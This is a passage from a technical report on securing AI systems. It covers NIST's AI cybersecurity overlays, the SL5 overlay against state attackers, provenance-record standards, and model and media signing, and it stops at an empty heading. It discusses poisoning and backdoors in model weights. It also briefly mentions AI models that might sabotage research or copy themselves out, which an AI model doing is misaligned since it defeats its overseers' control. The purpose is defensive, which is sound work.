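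NIST links PR.DS-01 to SI-7. Megas and colleagues copied this link unchanged from an existing table that maps the Cybersecurity Framework to SP 800-53 for every kind of system, so the link would be the same if the insurer had no AI.

Under SI-7, an organisation uses tools to detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information that it has listed, and takes predefined actions when it finds any. Because SI-7 is in the moderate baseline, an insurer that has adopted the baseline already runs such checks, but perhaps only on its operating systems and business applications. For the claims model, it would add the weights, the 40,000 documents, their labels and the training settings to the list. It might also decide that the claims service should refuse to load altered weights and send every claim to a human adjuster until somebody has investigated. An AI overlay could usefully recommend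 such entries, but SI-7 is still only a candidate for the predictive AI overlay.

NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, has them examine records, interview staff and test mechanisms. NIST has not yet written a version of these procedures for model weights, but an assessor could reasonably ask the insurer for:

- the list of protected files, with the hash of each, the date and the person who approved it
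- the log of comparisons for the past three months, and an account of what staff did about each mismatch
- an explanation, from the people responsible, of who can approve a new hash after retraining
- a demonstration on a test system, in which the assessor changes one byte of the weights and tries to start the claims service.

The question about retraining is the most likely to cause trouble. Every retraining produces new weights and therefore a new hash. If the same engineer can retrain the model and approve the hash, a dishonest engineer can replace the weights and make the check pass. The insurer would also need CM-3, which covers change approval, and preferably a second person to approve changes.

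If the insurer passes, the assessor has strong evidence that nobody has secretly altered the files since their hashes were recorded. The check can't reveal forged claims that were already in the archive when it arrived, or a backdoor in the downloaded weights, and it doesn't measure how many forged invoices get past the model. To cover Measure 2.7 properly, the insurer would have to repeat the exercise for those risks, for example by tracing the risk of forged invoices to CA-8 and hiring testers to submit some.

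### The January 2026 workshop and the state of the drafts

NIST discussed both the profile and the overlays at a public workshop on 14 January 2026. Its slides, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), explain why it put so much effort into priorities. Chief information security officers had told NIST that they were fully occupied with daily operations and needed help deciding what to do first. They also did not want NIST to "reinvent the wheel". NIST also heard that security specialists and AI specialists receive largely separate training and use different terms.

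NIST later reported that participants supported the profile. They asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date, but they also wanted resources detailed enough to implement, especially for smaller organisations. Splitting the work into two projects is a sensible way to meet both requests, since NIST can keep the profile general and revise the overlays more often. However, the profile is of limited use to a small company until the overlays exist.

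Several comments concerned gaps the insurer would face. Participants said AI systems are commonly difficult to test, and discussed metrics, benchmarks and certification as ways to help. They suggested cryptographic signing and AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system, to protect supply chain integrity. They also asked for more examples involving agents and for a version of the profile that can be filtered or loaded into software. They did not settle who should be accountable when an AI system causes a security failure.

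NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the comment period. The NCCoE held three online working sessions in April and May, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) appeared in August.

The drafts are late. NIST first aimed to publish an overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By the January outline, the target for the predictive overlay had moved to the third quarter, April to June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the overlays, expected the profile and the predictive overlay in the summer and the overlay for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 2 December, NIST still listed the January outline as the latest text.

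| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0; SP 800-53; SP 800-218A | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Initial preliminary draft of December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing them in mid-November. The next version will be the initial public draft |
| Overlay methodology (IR 8605) and predictive overlay (IR 8605A) | Annotated outline of January 2026, with no full draft |
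| Overlays for generative AI (IR 8605B), AI developers (IR 8605C) and agents (IR 8605D) | Planned, with no published draft |

NIST planned to finish all the overlays in 2027 if it had the resources. The attack codes in the outline come from the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, so NIST will have to check them against the new draft edition, which adds an index of attacks on agents.

### An overlay for defence against states

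Groups outside NIST can write overlays too. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its own SP 800-53 overlay, also labelled a preliminary draft. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the level that could plausibly stop the most capable states, according to a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

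Unlike a fraudulent claimant, the attacker described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) can mount operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The standard is mainly meant to protect an AI company close to automating its own research, whose weights would be worth that much effort. It is written as an overlay on SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use that catalogue and because an overlay shows only what is new.

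Their main additions are much more drastic than anything in NIST's outline:

- The company keeps its model development network air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks. Where the network links several buildings, two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, and both must pass validation under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for testing cryptographic modules.
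- Systems that can read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within that network. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed.
- The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. SP 800-53 has no equivalent for these construction rules.
- The chips that run the models protect their memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
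- Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each level. Critical operations on the weights need two people's approval.
- The company screens all outside data for attacks before letting any into the network.

The enclaves also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection can carry only 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who had defeated every other safeguard would still need 200 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would make it harder for the company to train one model across several sites, because that requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data, and under the draft anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

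Much of this would be pointless for the insurer, which started from weights that anyone can download. But Thiergart and colleagues also rely on SI-7, the control at the end of the insurer's trace, through its enhancement SI-7(15), under which the company checks signatures on code before running it. Both organisations can therefore use the same catalogue and the same basic check, with very different amounts of protection around it.

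Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions will map. The draft treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but it does not yet include measures specific to them. Some of the hardware isn't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

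They also list three open questions that could change the design. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. They are unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data, and they call today's best measures insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also ask whether even several encryption devices in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state. If not, companies may have to give up training a model across several sites, or find a way to do so by shipping drives between the sites.

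## What a provenance record must contain

Inspecting data does not reliably find malicious content, so an organisation also needs to know where its data came from and what happened to it on the way. The insurer would keep one record for its 40,000 claim documents and another for the model it downloaded. Several government agencies and standards groups have described what such records should contain. They agree on most fields but differ a lot on which may be left empty.

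### The joint guidance of May 2025

The advice most directly concerned with security is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary for a private insurer. In CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the agency particularly encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. The guidance has ten practices:

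1. Use data from reliable sources and track its provenance.
2. Use hashes to check that nobody has altered the data in storage or in transit.
3. Sign the original data and every later revision.
4. Process the data in a trusted computing environment.
5. Classify the data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt the data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep the data on certified storage devices.
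8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing real names with realistic false ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat risk assessments regularly.

Practices 1 to 3 largely determine what goes into a provenance record, and practice 5 adds a sensitivity level. The other practices protect the data but have little to do with its history.

The agencies recommend keeping the record in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. Suppose an engineer at the insurer notices that a scanning error turned a $720 repair into a $7,200 one. She leaves the wrong entry in place and adds the corrected document as a new, signed entry with a note of what she changed. If someone later doubts the correction, the insurer can see who made it and go back to the earlier version. The agencies also advise checking the database's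 certificate at every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop training and audit the whole database for changes.

An organisation may sometimes need to delete old material. An insurer has an especially good reason, because a claimant may have a legal right to have a medical record erased. The insurer could keep only hashes and descriptions in the permanent ledger and put the documents in ordinary storage, where it can delete them.

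The insurer's ledger starts on the day the data arrive. For anything earlier, the insurer depends on its suppliers, and the agencies suggest that buyers "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a broker that has never looked for forged claims doesn't know of any and can sign honestly. Ideally, the agencies say, data curators and model developers would explain how they filtered their data and provide test results showing that the filters work. The insurer should ask its broker for this stronger evidence. The publisher of its open-weight model is probably less likely to provide it, because it has no contract with the insurer. The agencies advise caution with any foundation model that comes without such assurances.

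The agencies consider missing metadata itself a security risk because people may misinterpret data they know little about. They recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and filling gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. Attackers can also alter metadata, so it needs the same protection as the documents it describes.

A good record also helps to explain changes in a model's behaviour. The agencies give the example of a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres without notice. The insurer's broker might similarly start converting repair bills from pounds to euros. The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest data drift, in which the input data slowly become different from the training data, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. That rule would mislead the insurer, because a harmless currency conversion causes an abrupt change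 and a backdoor barely changes the overall results. A dated note such as "amounts converted to euros from 1 June" would explain the change much faster.

### Bills of materials for AI

The joint guidance describes good practice but doesn't list the fields a record should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has written such a list for AI systems by extending the software bill of materials (SBOM). The group includes the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies and worked with the European Commission. It started from *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper that Germany's BSI published with its partners. The list is voluntary, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's ANSSI, notes that it will probably change as AI develops.

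The list has 50 elements in seven groups. Thirteen describe models, including the producer, the version, the licence, the training methods and the earlier model from which a developer derived this one. Ten describe datasets:

- name, description, content and identifier
- hash
- provenance, which covers the origin, the creator, and how people collected, processed and labelled the data
- statistical properties
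- sensitivity, such as whether the data include medical records
- the software used to make the dataset, and any earlier dataset it came from
- licence

The hash element for datasets has two weaknesses. The list has no element for the algorithm that produced the hash, as it does for models, so a recipient may have to guess how to recompute it. The example is also a single hash of the dataset file. If one of the insurer's 40,000 documents changed, the hash would show that the dataset had changed but not which document.

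The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group distinguishes the author of a record from the producer of the thing it describes. This matters when a supplier provides no record and the insurer has to write its own. An author who doesn't have the model file, for instance, should mark the file's hash as unknown.

These elements add to those for ordinary software, which CISA and its partners updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 group also warns that a bill of materials does little by itself. Organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners, so that when they receive a warning about a component, they can find every system that contains it.

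### SPDX and CycloneDX

A list of elements doesn't specify a file format, so two organisations that both record a "source" may write it in ways that the other's software can't read. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which came out of OWASP, are the main formats for exchanging bills of materials, and both now cover AI. CycloneDX began in 2017 and became an international standard of the industry body Ecma in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*. SPDX 3 is going through ISO as a draft standard, ISO/IEC DIS 5962.

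SPDX 3.0 has nine profiles, and only the Core profile is mandatory. SPDX describes the Dataset profile as covering sources, collection, processing, quality and restrictions on use. The AI profile covers a model's architecture, training and performance. The conformance sections of *Dataset* and *AI* each contain only two rules, both about licences. Every dataset or AI package must have exactly one "declared" licence, which is what the supplier stated, and exactly one "concluded" licence, which is what the record's author believes applies. If the broker declares that its archive is free for any use, and the insurer's lawyers find that the clinics allowed only research, the record will show both.

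*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the next version of SPDX, which adds more provenance information and brings the fields closer to the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. SPDX published the first release candidate for testing and warned that some features could change or be removed before the final version.

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* includes an example record for a text-to-speech model. The record lists the earlier model that the developer built on, with its version number and a link to its model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits), and has a separate reference to the training dataset. The insurer could use the same structure, listing the downloaded model as the earlier model and the claims archive as the training dataset. If the publisher later withdrew the weights, the insurer could search its records for every model derived from them.

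### NIST's zero draft

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for documents that dataset and model providers publish. NIST calls the text a "zero draft" because it plans to give the finished version to INCITS/AI, the US committee that contributes to international AI standards. If that committee and then ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee accept it, NIST will be one of many participants deciding what the standard says. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026.

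The draft has two levels. In the flexible base template for datasets, only the identifying information is required. A stricter "default profile" adds dozens of subfields and marks each as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. Suppose the insurer's broker wanted to follow the default profile. It would have to provide:

- a short description, a version number and a release date
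- the licence terms
- the period that the claims cover
- any personal information the dataset is known to contain
- the results of checks on whether the data suit their intended purpose
- something about the composition and provenance of the data.

The last requirement is much weaker than it looks, because the provider has to put something relevant in a required main field but doesn't have to fill in any particular subfield. The subfield for sources is only recommended, and those for acquisition methods, chain of custody and a cryptographic signature are optional. The broker could therefore publish a conforming record without naming a clinic or garage, explaining how it got the documents, or supplying a hash.

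Amironesei and Dunietz explain that details in public documentation that help a buyer may also expose private information or help an attacker. This is a fair reason to let the broker withhold its clients' names, but a weak one for making the signature optional, because a signed list of hashes reveals almost nothing about what the documents say. The signature field is well designed. It holds a signed manifest with one or more hashes for the items in the dataset, so it can identify an altered document, unlike the G7 example.

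The draft lets buyers fix this themselves, because anyone may write a profile that makes more fields compulsory. For example, a group of insurers could require sources, custody and a signed manifest, then buy only from brokers who conform. Brokers could give the confidential parts to customers without publishing them.

### Other standards and the public summaries

The ISO/IEC 5259 series defines measures of data quality for analytics and machine learning, such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how an organisation can manage quality over time. It would help the insurer show that its archive has too few flood claims. It is less useful as a list of provenance fields, and its measures may not expose forged claims, since a set of these can also be complete, balanced and representative.

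The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards for data buyers. It sorts the fields into source, provenance and use. The fields include who issued the dataset, where and how the data originated, the licence, and where to find evidence of consent. Consent is important for medical claims, and a buyer could easily forget to ask about it.

Two laws require public summaries of training data. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They list their data by type, such as public datasets, licensed private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, they name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies. Under the Commission's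 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the additional training uses roughly a third of the original computing power. The insurer would therefore have nothing to publish, but it could read the summary for the model it downloaded. Article 10 of the Act, which sets separate data rules for high-risk systems, requires more.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI systems to the public in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and how the developer cleaned or modified them. The insurer's claims model would probably fall outside the law because only the insurer's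 staff use it.

Both summaries are more useful to copyright holders and consumers than to someone looking for tampering. Neither includes a hash, so a reader can't tell whether a dataset in the summary is the same as the one on a download site.

The table compares the fields that matter most for tracing data. Entries not labeled "required" or "recommended" are available or advised, but optional.

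| | Source | Licence | Collection method | Transformations | Integrity value | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies | Track the origin | Not listed | Part of the metadata | New entry for each lasting change | Hashes and signatures | Whoever signs each revision |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Under provenance | Separate element | Under provenance | Under provenance, including labelling | One hash | Creator |
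| SPDX 3.0, Dataset profile | Field available | Required, both declared and concluded | Field available | Field available | Field available | Supplier or originator |
| CycloneDX | Supplier and earlier versions | Field available | Free text | Pedigree | Field available | Supplier or manufacturer |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, default profile | Recommended | Required if outsiders get the data under set terms | Optional | Recommended if the provider processed the data | Optional | Recommended |
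| EU template | Required, by type | Partly, through the data types | Required for scraped data | Limited | None | Provider |
| AB 2013 | Required | Required in outline | Dates of collection required | Required in outline | None | None |

### Whether the formats lack fields for AI

*AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026) argues that SPDX and CycloneDX do not capture AI-specific metadata such as dataset lineage, hyperparameters and details of the training environment. It therefore proposes a new format, a "model bill of materials" with post-quantum signatures.

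The current texts contradict the claim about hyperparameters. SPDX has a *hyperparameter* field for recording them, and its examples include learning rate and batch size. CycloneDX model cards typically contain training parameters too, according to the documentation for SBoM, a software library that reproduces the CycloneDX 1.7 definitions.

Both formats also cover dataset lineage, but CycloneDX does so better. In CycloneDX, a model's record can point to a separate record for each training dataset. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field can hold the source, quality and pre-processing of training data, but only as free text. One company might write "claims from UK clinics, names removed" and another might write three pages, so a program can't reliably search thousands of entries for every model trained on data from one clinic.

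Campbell's case is strongest for the training environment. SPDX has a Build profile that records parameters and environment variables, and CycloneDX's text-to-speech example links to a separate file on how the developer made the base model. However, SPDX designed its Build profile for software builds in general, so the insurer would have to treat a fine-tuning run as a kind of software build, and organisations might do this in different ways.

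Most of the fields already exist, but the larger problem is that nobody is required to fill them in. A new format alone wouldn't solve this. Campbell argues more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that no existing format combines provenance, evidence from each stage of a model's life and long-lasting signatures in one record that an auditor can check. Campbell has not yet tested the proposed format in practice.

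### A record for the 40,000 documents

Suppose the broker bought 31,000 of the documents directly from clinics and garages, and the other 9,000 from a smaller broker that has since gone out of business. The insurer's record might look like this:

| Field | What the insurer can record | What the seller cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Claims archive, version 3, with 40,000 documents | – |
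| Source | 31,000 documents from named clinics and garages, and 9,000 from the smaller broker | The clinics and garages behind the 9,000 |
| Licence | The insurer may train models for its own use but may not resell the data | Proof that the smaller broker had the right to sell |
| Collection method | Scans of paper and electronic claims, bought under contract | How the smaller broker got its documents |
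| Period covered | Claims from 2019 to 2024 | – |
| Transformations | The broker removed names in April and converted the scans to text | Any changes the smaller broker made |
| Labels | "Quick payment" or "investigation", from adjusters' decisions | Which adjuster made each decision, and why |
| Sensitivity | Diagnoses, injuries and repair addresses | Evidence of consent for the 9,000 |
| Integrity value | One hash for the archive and one for each document, from the day of sale | Hashes from the clinics and garages |
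| Responsible person | The broker's data manager until delivery, then a named employee of the insurer | Anyone responsible before the broker |

Most of the gaps concern what happened before the broker received the documents. Hashes made on the day of sale can't fill them, even for the 31,000 documents with known sources.

The insurer could train one model with the 9,000 documents and one without, and leave them out if accuracy hardly changes. If it needs them, it could follow the agencies' advice to fill gaps from reference data, for instance by looking up every garage in the official company register. This would catch a backdoor whose trigger is the name of an invented garage, though a more careful attacker would use a real one. The insurer should also mark the source on each document instead of only describing the archive as a whole. If the police later find that one clinic forged its claims,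 the insurer can remove that clinic's documents and retrain, instead of throwing away all 40,000.

### How often records are missing or wrong

Published records are often incomplete. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and compared the licences they found with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. Many errors came from people repackaging and re-uploading other people's datasets.

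Model records have different gaps. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. Fewer than one in five cards had anything in the limitations or evaluation sections, which the insurer would need most when choosing a model.

Both audits covered public collections from several years ago, so their rates may not apply to a commercial broker today. A broker's customers can demand better records, but the broker also has a reason to hide weak rights to its data. The insurer should at least ask for the original contracts behind a sample of the documents, because a licence field copied from one website to another can look complete and still be wrong. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that collects metadata on a model or dataset from several sites, drafts a bill of materials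 and flags disagreements, including any about licences. A person would still have to read the contracts to decide which licence is correct.

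## How datasets and models are signed and checked

A provenance record helps the insurer only if the insurer can tell who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature makes both checks possible, for the record and for the files it describes. Models are awkward to sign because they consist of many files, some tens of gigabytes, and usually reach users through download sites that the developer does not control.

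### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software, has a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Suppose the developer of the insurer's open-weight model publishes four files: two that hold the weights, one with configuration settings, and one for the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure that would go like this:

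1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes the four file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file that travels with the model.
5. If the developer wishes, it also records the signature in a public log.

The insurer's software checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes of the four files it received, and compares them with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a model from IBM. The check succeeds on the signed files, then fails after someone deletes the configuration file.

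The developer could sign each file separately instead, but then an attacker could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A single hash of the whole model would prevent this, but anyone who needed only one file would have to download and hash everything. A signed manifest avoids both problems. It also lets a computer hash several files at once, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 60-gigabyte model takes only a minute.

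The same method works for data. In an OpenSSF interview from July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind OMS, said the software treats a model as a folder of files and would need almost no changes to sign datasets. The insurer's broker could sign a manifest with 40,000 hashes, one for each claim document.

A developer that signs models with a long-lived key has to guard it for years. OMS also works with Sigstore, a free public service that avoids such keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using the service by default. The training system logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The system signs one model in that time and then discards the key. An entry in Sigstore's public log shows that the signature dates from those ten minutes, so users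 can still verify it years later.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A public log is useful only if its operator can't quietly remove or rewrite entries. Most such logs rely on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For the developer's four files, the tree looks like this, where H is the hash function and + means joining two hashes end to end:

```
              root = H(h12 + h34)
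             /                   \
    h12 = H(h1 + h2)       h34 = H(h3 + h4)
      /        \             /         \
     h1        h2           h3         h4
 weights 1  weights 2    settings   tokenizer
```

If anyone changes the settings file, h3 changes, and so do h34 and the root. To check the file, the insurer needs h4, h12, and the root from a source it trusts. It computes h3 from the file, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the trusted root, the file has not changed.

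With four files, this saves almost nothing over a list, but each doubling of the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for 40,000 documents needs at most 16 hashes, and one for a million log entries needs 20. The broker could prove to the police that a particular forged claim was in its archive by giving them that document and 16 hashes, without showing them the other 39,999 documents. OMS uses a plain list, although CoSAI suggests also computing a root hash so that other documents can refer to a whole model by one value.

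In a transparency log, the entries at the bottom of the tree are signatures instead of files. The operator publishes the root and gives each signer a short proof, like the one above, that its signature is in the tree. As the log grows, the operator can also prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Anyone who kept an earlier root can therefore catch an operator that has deleted an entry.

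If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the log leaves public evidence but doesn't prevent the signing. Someone still has to check the log, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS software, advises signers to monitor it for unexpected uses of their own identity.

### The insurer's check and how it can fail

The insurer should decide whose signature it will accept before it downloads anything. It can look up the developer's signing identity in the developer's documentation and add it to its deployment policy. CoSAI recommends checking the signer against such a policy before checking the integrity of the files. The policy can also exclude risky file formats. According to Google (2025), attackers can exploit the way some models are saved to make them run hidden code, so the insurer should finish the check before opening the files.

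A thief with the developer's private key can sign doctored models that pass the insurer's check until the developer notices and revokes the key, and the insurer hears about it. A large quantum computer could also work out private keys from public ones for today's common algorithms. Sigstore leaves no old key to steal, but a thief can steal a login instead. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that let an attacker with a single stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. The insurer should update its verification software, because an old copy may still accept such signatures.

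The insurer might also trust the wrong signer. Maruseac said in the OpenSSF interview that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, which Meta develops. Only one belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar model name is not enough. The owner of such an account could correctly sign an altered model under the account's name. A valid signature leads only to an account, which an attacker can open under a false name, so Google (2023) is too optimistic when it argues that users could trace a tampered model with a valid signature directly to the malicious actor.

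Someone could also change a file after the check. If the insurer verifies the model on Monday and loads it on Friday, anyone who can write to its storage has four days to replace the weights. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Software that checks files automatically may not check the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but customers must check the signature separately.

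Signature checks have smaller gaps too. By default, the OMS software ignores files related to Git, a version control system, so a successful check doesn't cover them. An attacker who controls the download site could also offer an old version of the model with a known flaw. The developer's signature on it would be genuine, so the insurer should check the version number as well.

The developer's signature won't match the fine-tuned model, so the insurer has to sign its own version, preferably with a record of the original's hash.

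### What a valid signature proves

If none of this has gone wrong, the insurer knows that someone with the developer's key or login signed exactly these files, but not whether the model sorts claims well, is safe, or contains a backdoor. Like a matching hash, a valid signature does not help if the poisoning happened before the files were signed.

A developer can also sign statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims ("this model has this hash"), provenance claims ("we made it from these inputs by this process") and property claims ("it scores 94% on this test"). The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. CoSAI says users should choose which signers to trust and stop trusting any who turn out to have signed a false claim. That should work reasonably well for test scores, which other people can try to reproduce, but it works badly for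 a claim that the training data were clean, because no one may ever discover that the claim was false.

CoSAI is wrong to say that signing tools make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can protect a developer from blame for a copy that someone else altered. But if the developer's own model is faulty, the signature is good evidence that the developer released it.

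### How many public models are signed

There seems to be no published count of public models with OMS signatures. The closest figure is for an older method, in which developers sign each change they make to a model's online folder. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders had to rely on Hugging Face's own "verified" label to check these signatures because the site did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

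Adoption has since improved on at least some sites. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has built signing into its upload software and verifies the signatures on its servers, according to Maruseac. He also wants PyTorch and similar software to refuse any model whose signature fails verification, which would protect users who never check signatures themselves.

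If the model has no signature, the insurer can ask the developer for the hashes through a separate channel. It can also sign the files on the day they arrive, which will at least expose any later change.

### Signing the history as well

An OMS signature on a finished model doesn't show how the model was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides this information through build attestations, which are signed statements of how a system produced a file. According to the SLSA specification, they are meant to let users verify that the build met their expectations and let others repeat the build.

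For the insurer's claims model, the attestation might identify the training service, the version of the code, the downloaded model, the claims archive and the finished weights, with a hash for each file. The training service should sign it automatically, using a key that no engineer can access. If an engineer later replaced the weights by hand, the new file would have no attestation, and the claims service could refuse to load it. Repeating the build is a weaker check for models than for ordinary software, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. Two untampered training runs can therefore produce slightly different weights, which have different hashes.

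*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a fuller set of training claims:

- the datasets, their versions and how the training program sampled from them
- the training code and configuration
- the software environment
- hyperparameters and random seeds
- the type of chip and its drivers
- start and end times, training logs and hashes of the resulting files.

The training system would sign these claims through Sigstore and tie them to the model's hash, so that nobody could attach them to another model. This takes little extra computing, because the system only has to hash files and write records. Engineering work and storage are probably the larger expenses. The insurer has to store old datasets because an auditor can't check a dataset's hash without the dataset itself.

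A signed record is only as trustworthy as the computer that wrote it. *Atlas* (2025) combines provenance records with hardware security features that make it harder for someone who controls the machine to falsify the records. This requires machines with those features, and *Atlas* lists better coverage of specialised AI chips as future work. That gap is serious because most training runs on those chips.

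*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The insurer could prove to a regulator that it had fine-tuned its model on an approved archive while keeping the medical claims secret. The proof wouldn't show that the archive was clean, and producing such proofs generally takes far more computing than the original calculation.

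Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would extend the chain to the model's outputs. If a claimant disputed a decision, a signature could then show which version of the model made it. Sharif notes that no system in commercial use does this yet.

The current OMS format requires a separate file for each attestation, so a model that has gone through many steps could come with dozens of files. OpenSSF plans to combine the attestations in version 2. It first proposed a file with one attestation per line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. This would make it easy to hide a suspicious dataset by removing the line that names it.

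### Content Credentials for photographs

The insurer also receives photographs of dented cars and flooded kitchens, some of which may come from an image generator. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for attaching signed histories to images, video and other media. These histories are publicly known as Content Credentials.

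Suppose a claimant photographs a damaged car. The camera writes several assertions, such as that the photograph is new and that the image has a certain hash. C2PA requires at least one assertion that states whether the file is new or an existing file opened for editing. The camera then bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest inside the image file. If the claimant later crops the picture, the editing program can add its own manifest that refers to the first.

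The insurer's validator, the program that checks the manifest, verifies the signature and the hashes. It also checks the signer's certificate against a trust list of the certificates and issuers it accepts. Without this list, anyone could create a certificate with the name "Nikon" and use it to sign a manifest that the validator would accept.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature identifies the signing key and shows that nobody has changed the metadata since signing, but doesn't certify that the assertions in the metadata are true. A claimant could generate a picture of a dented car, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen. The camera would correctly sign the result as a new photograph, even if the real car had no dent.

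An insurer would be wrong to treat a photo as suspicious only because its manifest is missing. C2PA states that its design does not protect against complete removal of the manifest. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An honest claimant who sends a photo through a messaging app may therefore remove the manifest without knowing it.

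The NSA and its partner agencies (2025) describe a partial remedy called Durable Content Credentials, which adds a hidden watermark and a fingerprint of the image. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that it can survive long enough to lead a reviewer to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

### The formal analysis of April 2026

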